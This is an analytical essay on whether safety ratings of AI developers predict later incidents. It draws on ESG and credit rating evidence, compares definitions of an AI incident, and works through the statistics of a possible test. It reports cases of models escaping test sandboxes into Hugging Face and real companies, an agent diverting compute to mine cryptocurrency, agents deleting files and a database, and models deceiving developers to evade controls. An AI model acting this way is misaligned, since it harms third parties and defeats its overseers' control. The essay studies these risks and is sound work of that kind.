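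There is some evidence that ESG ratings add predictive information beyond a company's past violations. *Do ESG Ratings and Violation Records Complement or Substitute Each Other?*, a thesis on American public companies, concludes that each helps forecast negative news.

When Sustainalytics changes the weights of its criteria, part of each firm's score changes too. *ESG Ratings Management* found that this part hardly predicted toxic releases up to two years later. *Must social performance ratings be idiosyncratic?* instead weights each feature by how much it helps to predict social controversies, and reports that the resulting models can predict them. SecurityScorecard similarly adjusts its weights to fit breaches, and both methods need plenty of past cases.

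Several other studies suggest that ESG ratings give too much credit for promises. *What you see is not what you get* (Kathan, Utz and colleagues, 2025) separated what large European companies say about their environmental efforts from what they do. According to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, scores from LSEG, which owns Refinitiv, had a correlation of 0.57 with companies' claims and −0.26 with their performance. Between 2015 and 2023 the claims grew by roughly 40%, while performance hardly changed. Andersen, Bams and Otten measured companies' commitment to environmental management and their pollution separately, and only the pollution measure had predictive power.

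Companies may need time to fulfil their promises. Bams and van der Kroft (2022), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, reported that companies with higher ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and FTSE had worse sustainable performance, because the improvements they promised had not happened up to 15 years later. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026), a revised version, predicts that aspirations will turn into performance increasingly often. A company might start with a policy on employee safety, then set up safety teams and training, and eventually have fewer accidents. If so, a rating of policies could predict performance in the long run but still be useless to someone signing a two-year contract, because the score doesn't show how far along the company is.

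### Why credit ratings are easier to check

Credit ratings forecast a specific event, default. A company defaults when it misses a debt payment, goes bankrupt or makes its lenders accept less than it promised them. Each default has a date, and lenders who lose money usually speak up about it. A few cases need interpretation, such as a debt exchange that lenders may have accepted willingly, but two people counting defaults will usually get nearly the same number.

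Credit rating agencies publish their own default records. For its yearly default study, S&P groups companies by their rating on 1 January and counts how many in each group default by 31 December. A company stays in its January group even if S&P downgrades it during the year, so S&P can't improve its one-year record by downgrading a company the week before it defaults.

These are S&P's approximate long-run averages, from records that begin in 1981.

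| Grade | Companies that default within a year |
|---|---|
| AAA | None |
| AA | 0.02% |
| A | 0.05% |
| BBB | 0.15% |
| BB | 0.6% |
| B | 3% |
| CCC and below | More than 25% |

The default rate rises with each step down the credit rating scale, and a company rated B is about 20 times as likely to default as one rated BBB. Defaults add new evidence every year. S&P counted 153 worldwide in 2023 and 145 in 2024.

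Credit grades are better at ranking companies than at forecasting how many will default. Among companies rated BB or lower, about 1% defaulted in 2007 and about 10% in 2009. A lender who treated a grade as a fixed probability of default would have been badly wrong in at least one of those years, but could usually have used the grades to pick the safer of two borrowers.

So analysts can forecast from plans and prospects as well as from past conduct. Besides having clear accounts to work from, credit analysts can learn from decades of defaults which warning signs matter. KLD's analysts had no comparable record to help them judge whether a programme to prevent pollution would work.

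### The failure of AAA mortgage securities

Banks made mortgage securities by pooling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments in layers. Losses fell on the lowest layer first and reached the top layer only after using up everything below it. Because of this protection, rating agencies gave AAA grades to the top layers even when many of the borrowers had poor credit. The US Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

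For example, suppose a pool contains 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than 20 of them default. If the loans default independently, the top layer has about a one in 50 million chance of losing money.

Now suppose house prices have a 5% chance of falling sharply, and each loan's chance of default is 30% if they do and about 3.7% if they don't. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the top layer's chance of a loss is now about one in 20. An agency could estimate the average loan's risk correctly and still be wrong about the top layer's risk by a factor of more than two million.

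The top grade therefore depended on how likely the loans were to fail together. The agencies had little recent evidence about that, because American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s. Investors had come to trust AAA ratings mainly through bonds, which analysts assessed one borrower at a time. They extended that trust to securities whose safety depended on a model of thousands of borrowers. The banks' fees gave the agencies a reason to be lenient, but an agency without that incentive would still have misrated the securities if it used the wrong model.

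### Where ratings of AI developers fall

Most ratings of AI developers assess promises and policies. SaferAI's, for example, is more like KLD's ratings of strengths than its ratings of concerns. The Seoul tracker and the transparency index rate past conduct, but only whether developers published information, not whether they avoided harm. The Future of Life Institute's index covers both policies and conduct.

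Raters have good reasons for relying on policies, since companies publish them and the most severe risks have not yet caused any harm to count. But the ESG evidence suggests that a developer's record of incidents, adjusted for how much people use its systems, would predict next year's incidents better than the quality of its safety framework would. This is less clear for kinds of harm that haven't happened yet, for which a policy may be the only evidence available.

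AI ratings also focus more on rare disasters than on ordinary losses. SaferAI's criteria and much of the institute's index concern severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Any test in the near future will have to use more ordinary incidents, because only those are common enough. Even if developers with good grades have fewer of these incidents, they may be no less likely to cause a catastrophe, unless the same practices prevent both kinds of harm. Assuming otherwise would repeat the mistake that investors made with AAA ratings.

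Developers could also fail at the same time, as the mortgages did. They use similar training methods and safeguards, so if an attacker finds a way around a common safeguard, the same method may work against several highly rated developers. A hospital group that splits its work between two of them, in case one fails, would be less protected than it would expect from their separate ratings.

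## What counts as an AI incident, and how many a test would need

Testing whether ratings of AI developers predict incidents requires deciding which events to count. Credit analysts can count defaults, but AI has no equally clear event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Four prominent definitions differ so much that the same death can be an incident under three of them but not the fourth.

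### Four definitions

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that editors compile from press reports, court filings and other public documents. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they don't judge whether the allegation is true.

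The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes AI incidents from hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly do so. Harm includes breaches of intellectual property law, so breaking copyright law while training a model counts as an incident even if the model never hurts anyone.

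SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- death or injury because someone gained access to a model's weights, altered them or stole them
- death or injury because of a loss of control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident
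- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Only the last of these requires no actual harm, and it leaves out tests designed to provoke the deception.

The EU AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

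### Five hard cases

The table applies the wording of each definition to five invented cases. Lawyers and editors could dispute several of the entries.

| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man kills himself after months of talking to a chatbot | Yes, if someone alleges a link | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | No | Yes, if the chatbot contributed |
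| A user clones a voice and defrauds a pensioner | Yes | Yes, probably as harm to property | No | Only if the harm is serious |
| A developer reports a scam that it stopped before anyone lost money | Probably not | Hazard | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception | No | Possibly a hazard | No | No |
| A hospital modifies a model, which then gives a patient harmful advice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the harm to health is serious |

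The suicide is hard to classify because nobody can observe what the man would have done without the chatbot. The AI Incident Database can record the case as soon as his family sues. Under the EU rules, the developer has to judge for itself whether the chatbot contributed, probably long before a court does. Counts of lawsuits and EU reports could therefore differ widely even for the same set of deaths.

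It is also debatable whether a crime by a user, such as the fraud, should count against the developer. Atherton and McGregor count deliberate misuse as an incident even when the tool worked as designed. That makes sense for testing a rating that covers misuse prevention, but less sense for testing one that covers only a company's internal governance.

How to classify the scam that the developer stopped depends on whether the developer counts as part of the AI system. If someone outside the system prevents the loss, such as a bank clerk who blocks the transfer, Atherton and McGregor call it near harm. If a built-in safeguard works as designed, they usually don't. A developer's own fraud team is a less clear case, but Atherton and McGregor treat human operators and company procedures as potential parts of an AI system, so the team probably counts as a safeguard. The Future of Life Institute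 lists OpenAI's regular reports on misuse it has disrupted among the company's signs of progress. If an incident count included each case in those reports, the reports would worsen OpenAI's incident record while improving its rating.

A failure in a laboratory test can also affect systems outside the laboratory. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that a California official said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable in Europe.

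The hospital's case is an incident under three definitions, but none of them determines how much of the blame belongs to the developer. Anyone counting incidents per developer has to decide that separately.

### The counts available by December 2026

According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database held more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports, in September 2024, and it has grown since. Many of these incidents concern self-driving cars or discriminatory algorithms and do not involve the companies that safety raters grade.

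For the OECD's monitor, software collects news stories about AI, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD gives two daily averages for incidents and hazards together, about 10 and about 30, without reconciling them. That is roughly 3,700 or 11,000 a year. At either rate, the monitor adds several times as many events in a year as the AI Incident Database had gathered in total by September 2024.

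Neither law has yet produced a usable public count. California's emergency office, Cal OES, takes reports under SB 53 through a confidential portal (*California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). According to CalMatters (2025), the office will start publishing a report on critical safety incidents in 2027, but the public can't obtain the individual reports through records requests. In Europe, the European Commission has confirmed one filing by OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the company had filed no formal report on another incident, and that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentions a November stocktaking by the EU's AI Office that covered incidents,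 but no total for reports under the Act seems to be public.

California may soon expand incident reporting. The governor's office proposed the change in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), after what it calls dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) also wants California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

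### Exposure

The developer with the most users will tend to have the most incidents, even if its products are the safest. Aviation safety figures allow for this by dividing deaths by the distance passengers travel. According to the AI Incident Database, air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

Dividing by use can reverse the order of two developers, and so can changing the measure of use. The figures here are invented.

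| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 40 | 10 |
| Conversations | 20 billion | 2 billion |
| Incidents per billion conversations | 2 | 5 |
| Hours of work by AI agents | 8 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per million agent hours | 5 | 2.5 |

Developer A has four times as many incidents as B, but fewer than half as many per conversation and twice as many per hour of agent work. The right measure depends on the harm. It makes sense to count suicides per conversation and intrusions into other companies' computers per hour of agent work, so a test that combines the two has no good denominator. Conversations also vary in risk, since a product popular with lonely teenagers will have more dangerous ones than a product for accountants.

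### Developer or deployer

Many people use a model through a product that another company, the deployer, has built on it. If that product causes harm, the developer may have supplied a faulty model, or the deployer may have removed a safeguard. Atherton and McGregor list developers and deployers in separate fields, but an entry in either field shows only the company's role, not whether it was at fault.

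Suppose a developer's models are involved in 30 incidents a year, 20 of them in products that other companies built. The developer has 30 incidents if all of them count, but 10 if only those in its own products do. Counting only a developer's own products favours companies that sell mainly to other businesses, while counting everything disadvantages companies that release their weights openly, because anybody can then change the model and the developer can't stop them.

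Some incidents have no known developer. A victim of voice cloning rarely learns which company's software the fraudster used, so the incident isn't counted against any developer. If fraudsters prefer open models because the developer has no record of their use, these uncounted incidents will make developers of open models look safer than they are.

Legally required reports have a similar problem. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) covers the duty of high-risk AI system providers to report to national authorities, which was originally due to apply from August 2026. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the AI Office. A harm involving both kinds of company could produce two reports or, if each company blames the other, none. The EU's Code of Practice is meant to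 prevent such missed reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that have signed it must monitor the news and incident databases, and give customers and other outsiders a clear way to tell them about incidents.

### Reporting

A developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes what it finds can seem worse than one that does neither. Suppose an open developer has 10 incidents in a year and discloses 9, while a secretive one has 20 and discloses 6. The public will hear of more incidents at the open developer, even though it had half as many.

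KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and noted that other developers could have had such failures without disclosing them. By September, Mission Local had reported that Meta had also disclosed unauthorised access by its models.

Most raters reward openness, which also raises a developer's count of known incidents. A test that doesn't correct for this could find that developers with better ratings have more known incidents, even if those developers were safer.

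News coverage adds to the distortion, since a chatbot's mistake is a bigger story if the chatbot is famous. The OECD's monitor may also count some of these stories twice. It gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be counted as a separate event. A scandal about a well-known company is more likely to stay in the news for more than four days.

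The best remedy is to count events that a developer can't keep to itself, such as deaths that lead to court cases or intrusions that the victims detect. Hugging Face found and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own test. Compulsory reporting also helps, as it did in the study of hospital breaches, but only if companies comply. The Commission has tried to make that easier. A report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

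### About 70 incidents

Suppose a tester solves all these problems and splits developers into well-rated and poorly rated groups with equal exposure. If the ratings don't predict incidents, each incident is equally likely to come from either group. If the poorly rated group has twice the incident rate, two thirds of incidents will come from it on average.

The question is then how many incidents it takes to tell a half from two thirds. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The corresponding multipliers from the bell curve are 1.96 and 0.84. If p₀ is the poorly rated group's share of incidents when the ratings are worthless and p₁ its share when they are not, the number of incidents needed is

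n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 1/2 and p₁ = 2/3, this becomes

n = (0.98 + 0.396)² / (1/6)² ≈ 68

So a test needs about 70 incidents across the two groups, with roughly 47 expected in the poorly rated group and 23 in the other. The smallest statistically significant split would be 44 to 26.

The number of incidents a test needs depends heavily on how much the true incident rates differ. If the poorly rated group's rate is only 50% higher, the test needs about 190 incidents. If it is five times as high, like the breach rates that cyber security vendors report for their worst scores, about 15 are enough.

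A test also needs more incidents when use is split unequally between well-rated and poorly rated developers. If the poorly rated developers account for only a tenth of all use, their expected share of incidents is 10% when ratings don't predict incidents and 18% when their incident rate per unit of use is twice that of the other developers. Distinguishing between those two shares takes about 125 incidents.

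### Why nine firms are too few

The calculation that gives 70 incidents assumes that they are independent and that developers within a group all have the same rate. Neither assumption is likely to hold, so a test would probably need more than 70. If one faulty release causes 40 of the 70 incidents, the tester has about 31 separate events.

Developers with equal ratings will also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the ratings, such as the countries they sell in. Let k be the standard deviation of the incident rates of equally rated firms, divided by their average. If a firm has μ incidents on average, chance alone gives its count a variance of μ. The differences between firms add k²μ², so the total variance is 1 + k²μ times as large. With N incidents spread over F firms of similar size, μ is N/F, and the incidents carry roughly as much information as

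N / (1 + k²N/F)

independent ones. Nobody has measured k for AI developers, but suppose it is 0.5, so that equally rated firms typically have rates about 50% above or below their average. Then 70 incidents at nine firms are worth about 24 independent ones, and 700 are worth about 34. However large N becomes, the total never exceeds F/k², which is 36. Nine firms could have a million incidents and still not provide the information of 70 independent ones. That would take at least 18 firms.

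A simpler test ignores the number of incidents and ranks the nine firms by incident rate. Suppose three of them have good ratings. There are 84 ways to choose three firms out of nine, so the chance that the three well-rated firms have the three lowest rates by luck is 1 in 84, or 1.2%. Doubling this, because the ratings could also have been wrong in the opposite direction, gives 2.4%. If the three firms have the lowest, second-lowest and fourth-lowest rates, the figure rises to 4.8%, just under the usual 5% limit. Any worse result fails, so the ratings would have to be almost perfect for a test on nine firms to show that they predict incidents.

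Even if the ratings predicted incidents perfectly, there could be other explanations. The three firms with the best scores in the latest AI Safety Index are also among the richest and best known, and their wealth or prominence could be what reduces incidents. Following the same firms for more years would average out some of the luck, but it wouldn't separate the ratings from differences between the firms that never change.

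### Catastrophes that haven't happened

For catastrophes, the count a tester has to work with may well be zero. There is a simple rule for what zero events can show. If the chance of a catastrophe is p for each firm in each year, the chance of none in n independent firm-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of p that is still reasonably consistent with seeing nothing. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is approximately

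p = 3/n

By the rule of three, if no catastrophe occurs in n developer-years, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual rate per developer is about 3/n. If nine developers go three years without a catastrophe, n is 27 and the limit is about 11%. At that rate, the nine developers together would average about one catastrophe a year. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would all have to go about 333 years without one.

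The true rate could be anywhere between zero and the limit, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one value to another. It also can't show whether well-rated firms have fewer incidents than poorly rated ones. With three well-rated firms and six poorly rated ones, the exact limits after three years without an incident would be 28% and 15%. The well-rated firms get the higher limit only because there are fewer of them.

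The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same. Developers keep releasing more capable models, so three years without an incident from weaker models are poor evidence about the next three. If developers can fail together, as the mortgages did, their firm-years aren't independent, and the upper limit should be higher than 11%.

### Substitutes for rare outcomes

A test could count near misses instead of disasters, because they should be more common and some have the same causes. A model that breaks out of a test without doing damage is evidence of how well its developer contains its models. But reporting bias affects near misses more than harms, since there may be no victim to complain, and a developer with better monitoring will find more of them. Nobody knows how many near misses of a given type correspond to one catastrophe. A developer could also have many small escapes and still be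 good at preventing the theft of its weights.

Results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, avoid the exposure problem because a tester can give every model the same attacks. Testers can also run many attacks. If 4% of 1,000 attacks succeed against one model and 8% succeed against another, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Red-teaming is therefore much better than incident counts for comparing two models, but only slightly better for testing ratings, because there are still just nine firms to compare. Testers can also only try attacks they have thought of. And since the Future of Life Institute's grades already take account of safety benchmarks, a new round of similar tests would partly check the grades against the same kind of evidence used to set them.

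Broken commitments are public and fairly easy to date. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the highest scores in its index, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Higher-rated companies therefore seem to do worse on this measure, but a company that never promised to pause can't break that promise. Exposure here is the number of promises made, so a fair comparison would use the share that each company kept, with more weight on the important ones. A company that made a single easy promise would still do well, so the share needs to be read alongside what the company promised.

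## What the record shows so far about AI developers

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether developers with better safety ratings later have fewer incidents. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but don't test that assumption.

Nine rated firms are still too few for a strong test of whether ratings predict incidents. But the Future of Life Institute has published dated grades since December 2024, and comparing them with later events gives results that are not encouraging. Although xAI got the lowest grade for current harms about three weeks before its chatbot began producing sexualised images on a huge scale, many of the other serious cases concern the three companies with the best overall grades.

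### The nearest published studies

The closest thing to a test is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which collects 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. It checks whether companies that file reports with the US securities regulator had warned investors about the kind of harm that occurred. For half of the 1,901 incidents it could match, the company had not disclosed that kind of harm either before the incident or in its next filing.

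A company can disclose a risk and still have incidents of that kind. Tesla had disclosed the relevant kind of risk before 93% of its incidents, largely because its filings say it expects crashes involving its cars. The figure for Meta was 41%. Allmendinger and colleagues also describe earlier research that found an association between companies' cybersecurity risk disclosures and later breaches. That association weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks regardless of their exposure. AI ratings that reward disclosure could likewise become less informative as more disclosure becomes compulsory.

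Two other studies address different questions. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 incidents to 47 AI vendors to see whether the vendors' policies on reporting security flaws cover the problems that occur, but did not test whether vendors with better policies have fewer incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked an expert ranking of types of risk, not companies, against 7,714 incidents.

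### The grades and what followed

These are the Future of Life Institute's overall grades and scores before Summer 2026, starting with its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Z.ai appeared in the first two editions under its old name, Zhipu AI.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
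| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) |

The next table lists the main incidents and allegations. Most come from the incident sheet that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers for Summer 2026. Some dates come from the AI Incident Database's *xAI* and *OpenAI* pages, and the Meta case comes from the database's roundup for May to July 2026. The last column gives the company's rank in the latest edition published before the event.

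| Developer | Incident or allegation | Date | Rank beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok brings up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | May 2025 | 5th of 6 |
| xAI | Grok posts antisemitic statements praising Hitler | July 2025 | 5th of 6 |
| xAI | Grok makes sexualised images of real people, including children | From December 2025 | 4th of 8 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT allegedly helps a gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University | April 2025 | 3rd of 6 |
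| OpenAI | School shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada; OpenAI had banned the suspect's account but not told police | February 2026 | 2nd of 8 |
| Google | Jonathan Gavalas kills himself; his father's lawsuit blames the Gemini chatbot | October 2025 | 3rd of 7 |
| Anthropic | Hackers use Claude Code in attempts to break into about 30 targets | September 2025 | 1st of 7 |
| Anthropic | Claude's alleged role in targeting before a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran | February 2026 | 1st of 8 |
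| Meta | Advice from an internal AI agent allegedly exposes sensitive data to employees | March 2026 | 6th of 8 |
| Z.ai | Chinese authority says its app collected data without users' authorisation | May 2025 | 4th of 6 |
| DeepSeek | Researchers find an open database with over a million records | January 2025 | Not yet rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | An agent in training diverts computing power to mine cryptocurrency | By December 2025 | Probably not yet rated |

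Several of these are claims that no court has decided. OpenAI denies responsibility for the Florida shooting, and Google says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that the US military used Claude in the Minab strike.

OpenAI also faces suits over individual deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide and that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards. A Texas couple allege that ChatGPT told their 19-year-old son he could safely combine two drugs, and that he died of the overdose. Google has settled five suits over chatbots made by Character.AI, a company whose founders it had rehired. Google says Character.AI designed and managed its own models.

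A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers and endangering children. The verdict concerned the safety of Meta's platforms in general, and it is unclear how much of it relates to AI. The state alleged that Meta let minors use romantic chatbots, but Meta had asked the court to keep chatbots out of the trial.

More incidents happened too late to affect the Summer 2026 grades. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The AI Incident Database lists reports that Claude models compromised real companies' systems during security evaluations. In July, an Anthropic model acted against a real software project in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The AI Incident Database has since added reports that OpenAI's agents deleted users' files and a company's database.

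### Higher grades, more incidents

In a simple count, companies with better grades tend to have more incidents. If each death, attack or other case in the institute's sheet is counted once, Google has six, OpenAI five, Anthropic and DeepSeek two each, and the other four companies rated in December 2025 one each. The rank correlation between a company's December 2025 score and its number of cases is about 0.6. The correlation hardly changes if the five Character.AI suits are counted as one dispute.

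Larger counts show a similar pattern. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company that files with the US regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI and Meta have the most reported incidents of any developers, though the developer is unknown in almost half of all cases.

Differences in how much people use each company's products probably explain much of this. If people use OpenAI's products more than five times as much as another company's, OpenAI's five cases amount to a lower rate than that company's one. ChatGPT is probably used that much more than most of the lower-rated companies' products. Alphabet's total also includes incidents involving its search engine, which the safety raters don't assess. The databases rely on media coverage, so they miss more incidents at smaller companies and outside the English-speaking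 world, which may make DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba look safer than they are.

A developer's risk of incidents also depends on what its models can do. A company whose models cannot break out of a test environment will not have the kind of incident that OpenAI and Anthropic had in summer 2026. The developers with the most capable models are also the best rated, so such incidents will make high ratings look less accurate even if those developers take more care than others would with the same models.

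A count of incidents also doesn't measure their scale. The xAI case is one entry in the institute's sheet, but researchers estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children.

### The best match, and a false one

xAI is the strongest case for the ratings. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for Current Harms, with a score of 0.57 when no other company scored below 1.00. Grok began making the images on 25 December. Time reports that xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, but later investigations found that the separate Grok app could still produce such images.

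Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so heavier use doesn't explain this match. Visibility may explain part of it, because Grok posted many of the images publicly on X, where researchers could count them. Nobody can count what people make privately with other companies' tools.

A bigger problem is that the Current Harms grade was singled out in hindsight. xAI ranked fourth of eight overall, above Meta and all three Chinese developers, so only someone who had chosen the Current Harms grade in advance could claim a correct forecast. Even if the six domains had ranked the eight companies at random and independently, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of them put xAI last.

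The low grade also seems to have had a different cause from the harm. The institute attributes the grade to an exceptionally poor result on a language-model benchmark, while the harm came from an image tool. By then the press had covered Grok's "white genocide" replies, its praise of Hitler and the nude images of Taylor Swift that it reportedly made without an explicit request. A reader who ignored the grades and tracked incidents would also have picked xAI.

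DeepSeek's F from the Future of Life Institute can't have predicted the company's large data exposure, because the exposure happened in January 2025 and the institute first rated DeepSeek that July. The institute's sheet also dates a cyberattack on DeepSeek to January 2026, although the Reuters report it cites is from January 2025. A tester who copied the wrong date would count the attack as coming after two low grades.

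Some apparent misses are equally hard to date. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came two months after OpenAI's C+, but any mistake by the company came before the grade. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account eight months before the attack, and about a dozen employees had reportedly flagged the conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the police. The Florida shooting took place in April 2025, but the allegations about ChatGPT only became public in 2026, so reviewers in July and December 2025 could not have known about them.

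Such delays are normal. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days. The institute publishes a new edition about every six months, so many of the incidents that an edition should have predicted will become known only after the next one has replaced it.

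### When the rating includes past incidents

It will now be harder to test whether the institute's grades predict incidents, because the Current Harms domain has a new indicator, Major Safety Incidents & Response, which covers a company's publicly reported incidents and how it handled them. As with BitSight's score, a low grade may then predict later incidents only because companies that have had incidents tend to have more.

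Suppose a grade combines a company's past incidents, P, with everything else the rater looks at, Q. Both have the same spread and are unrelated to each other, and the grade is (1 − w)Q − wP. If Q has nothing to do with next year's incidents, while P correlates with them at r, the grade's correlation with next year's incidents is

−wr / √[w² + (1 − w)²]

If r is 0.7 and past incidents make up half of the grade, the correlation is −0.49. That would look like decent evidence for the rating, even though Q added no predictive value. If past incidents make up only a fifth of the grade, the correlation weakens to −0.17.

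With equal weights, the new indicator would count for less than 2% of the institute's total, so the problem would have little effect on the overall score. It could have a much larger effect on the Current Harms grade, because reviewers choose their own weights and the institute says that documented harms lowered the scores of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results. Outsiders can't tell how much the incidents counted, however. OpenAI's grade in the domain rose from C- to C in the same edition that listed its five cases. Companies can also earn credit under the indicator for a good response, and reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" the mining incident.

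Using the older grades only partly avoids this, because reviewers evidently already had the lawsuits in mind. The December 2025 edition had no incident indicator, but it advised OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims. It also advised Google to consider distancing itself from Character.AI.

The institute may still have been right to add the indicator. Past environmental harm predicted later harm better than the strengths KLD praised in its ESG ratings, and past incidents may be similarly useful for predicting incidents at AI developers. A buyer who wants the best forecast has reason to want them in the score. Testing whether the grades predict incidents requires separating past incidents out, and the institute could help by publishing the Current Harms grades with and without that indicator.

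### Current Harms or Safety Frameworks

The Current Harms grades seem to fit the incidents recorded after December 2025 better than the Safety Frameworks grades do. On Current Harms, xAI ranked last, and OpenAI scored 1.77, behind Google DeepMind and only 0.10 above DeepSeek. On Safety Frameworks, OpenAI scored 2.55, almost level with Anthropic, and xAI ranked fifth with 1.50 because it had published a framework while DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not. But none of those three had a recorded incident in the following months on the scale of xAI's.

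This rests largely on one company and one scandal, and the Current Harms grades are also unstable. In July 2025 OpenAI had the highest grade in that domain, a B, while xAI had a D+, the same as Meta and higher than DeepSeek. Five months later OpenAI had a C- and xAI had an F. The institute had replaced some of the tests in between, so the lower grades don't show that either company became more dangerous.

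There is also reason to doubt that benchmark-based grades can predict much of the harm. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children. The harm was most often associated with misuse, poor governance or how the system was deployed, rather than a defect in the model. In one case a 14-year-old boy killed himself after months of talking to a Character.AI persona. A benchmark that checks one reply at a time could pass every message in such a conversation. Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional because the coders agreed only moderately on which failure led to each incident.

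That doesn't make Safety Frameworks the better predictor, because frameworks mostly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A developer could fully follow an excellent framework and still do nothing to help a lonely teenager. Framework grades might better predict escapes from test environments, but so far those incidents have mainly involved the companies with the best framework grades.

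### A test that could start now

A better test would use scores recorded before the incidents happen. An independent group could publish a copy of each rater's latest scores, including the domain scores, on 1 January 2027 and leave it unchanged even if the raters later revised their scores.

The group would also define the outcomes in advance. It could count deaths and serious injuries alleged in court, intrusions that the victim confirms, and illegal content on a scale that a regulator confirms. Each event that passed a severity threshold would count once, however many articles or lawsuits it led to. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to code the severity of incidents, which the group could adapt.

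Incident reports need to be coded carefully. When the OWASP analysis applied its categories to a second set of 46 incidents, it reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. Allmendinger and colleagues did much better with a detailed codebook. A language model using it agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. Removing company names from the reports would help keep coders from judging firms with bad reputations more harshly.

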